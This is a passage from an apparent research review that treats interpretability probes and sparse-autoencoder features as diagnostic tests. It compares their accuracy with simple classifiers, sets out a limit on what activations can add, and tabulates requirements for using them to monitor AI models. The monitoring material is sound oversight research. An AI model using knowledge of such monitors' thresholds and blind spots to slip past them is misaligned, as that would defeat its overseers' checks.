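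With plenty of balanced training data, the researcher picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUROC fell slightly. SAE probes also did not help when training data were scarce or unbalanced. When labels were noisy or the test inputs differed from the training inputs, validation scores were no longer reliable, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did worse on average in both settings.

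An earlier study found a small advantage for SAE probes, but this may be because it compared them with weak alternatives. When every method read only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. Using each feature's highest value across all tokens raised the figure to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the standard methods could also combine information across tokens, so most of the apparent advantage came from reading more tokens.

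The test is slightly narrower than the medical one because the simulated researcher had to choose between an SAE probe and a standard method rather than combine them. Kantamneni and colleagues also do not judge SAEs in general by these results. The results show that high accuracy is not enough to recommend a feature as a classifier, because a simple probe may do as well or better.

Gao proves a more general limit on what any activation can add. Let O be everything that an observer can see, A an activation that the network computes from O, and Y the property to detect. Then

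I(Y; A | O) = 0

A unit's activation A is a function f of the input O, so once O is known, A cannot remove any remaining uncertainty about Y. Any detector h(A) could be replaced by h(f(O)), which uses only O. Many medical tests do not have this limit, because a blood sample contains information that is absent from the patient's description of the symptoms.

Activations can still be useful, because the result assumes an observer who can apply any rule to the input, however complicated. Pohl and colleagues describe the same situation in the brain, where information about an object can only be lost between one stage of visual processing and the next, yet the object's category is easier to read from later stages. A language model has likewise processed its input in ways that a small text classifier would have to learn from scratch. This may be why adding activations to text improved detection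 in two of Gao's four tests.

Researchers would have to compare the probe and the text classifier at several training set sizes to show that activations save training data, and give both detectors the same computing budget to show that activations save computation. Gao adds that neither result would mean that an activation reveals hidden intent. Both detectors must also receive the same inputs. If the model has read confidential instructions that the text classifier never saw, the probe may perform better only because of those instructions.

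### Requirements for each use

The accuracy a unit needs depends on what it is for. *Targeted test evaluation* (Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues, 2019) advises researchers to set minimum values for sensitivity and specificity before a study, based on the consequences of each kind of error. A first-stage test with a sensitivity of 99.9% and a specificity of only 30% can be worthwhile, because it spares 30% of people without the disease further testing and misses one case in 1,000. A probe with the same figures could save a monitoring system nearly a third of its calls to an expensive language model.

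Korevaar and colleagues also want the whole confidence interval to lie above each minimum. They describe a study of rules for diagnosing bacterial throat infections in children, with both minimums set at 85%. One rule exceeded both, but its confidence intervals extended below 85%, so the researchers judged its accuracy insufficient.

The table applies this approach to four uses of units. Steering needs the least diagnostic evidence and monitoring the most.

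| Use | Claim it depends on | Diagnostic requirements | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration: finding units worth studying | The activation carries some information about the concept | A rough AUROC on easy examples; the number of units searched; a retest of the best ones on new inputs | None at this stage |
| Explanation: saying what a unit responds to, or why a model gave an answer | The unit fires when the concept is present and stays silent otherwise | PPV and sensitivity on the same inputs at a stated threshold; hard negatives; blinded labels; tests of invariance | An intervention, if the claim is that the model uses the unit |
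| Steering: changing a unit to change the output | The edit has the intended effect | None if the edit is always on; the requirements for monitoring if a detector decides when to apply it | The effect on new prompts at the strength used, including prompts whose answers should stay the same |
| Monitoring: raising an alarm | The unit catches enough cases with few enough false alarms | Minimum sensitivity and maximum false-positive rate set in advance; a sample of real traffic; the base rate; a threshold set for whole tasks; a new check after every model update | An improvement over simpler detectors with the same inputs; evidence that alarms lead to better decisions |
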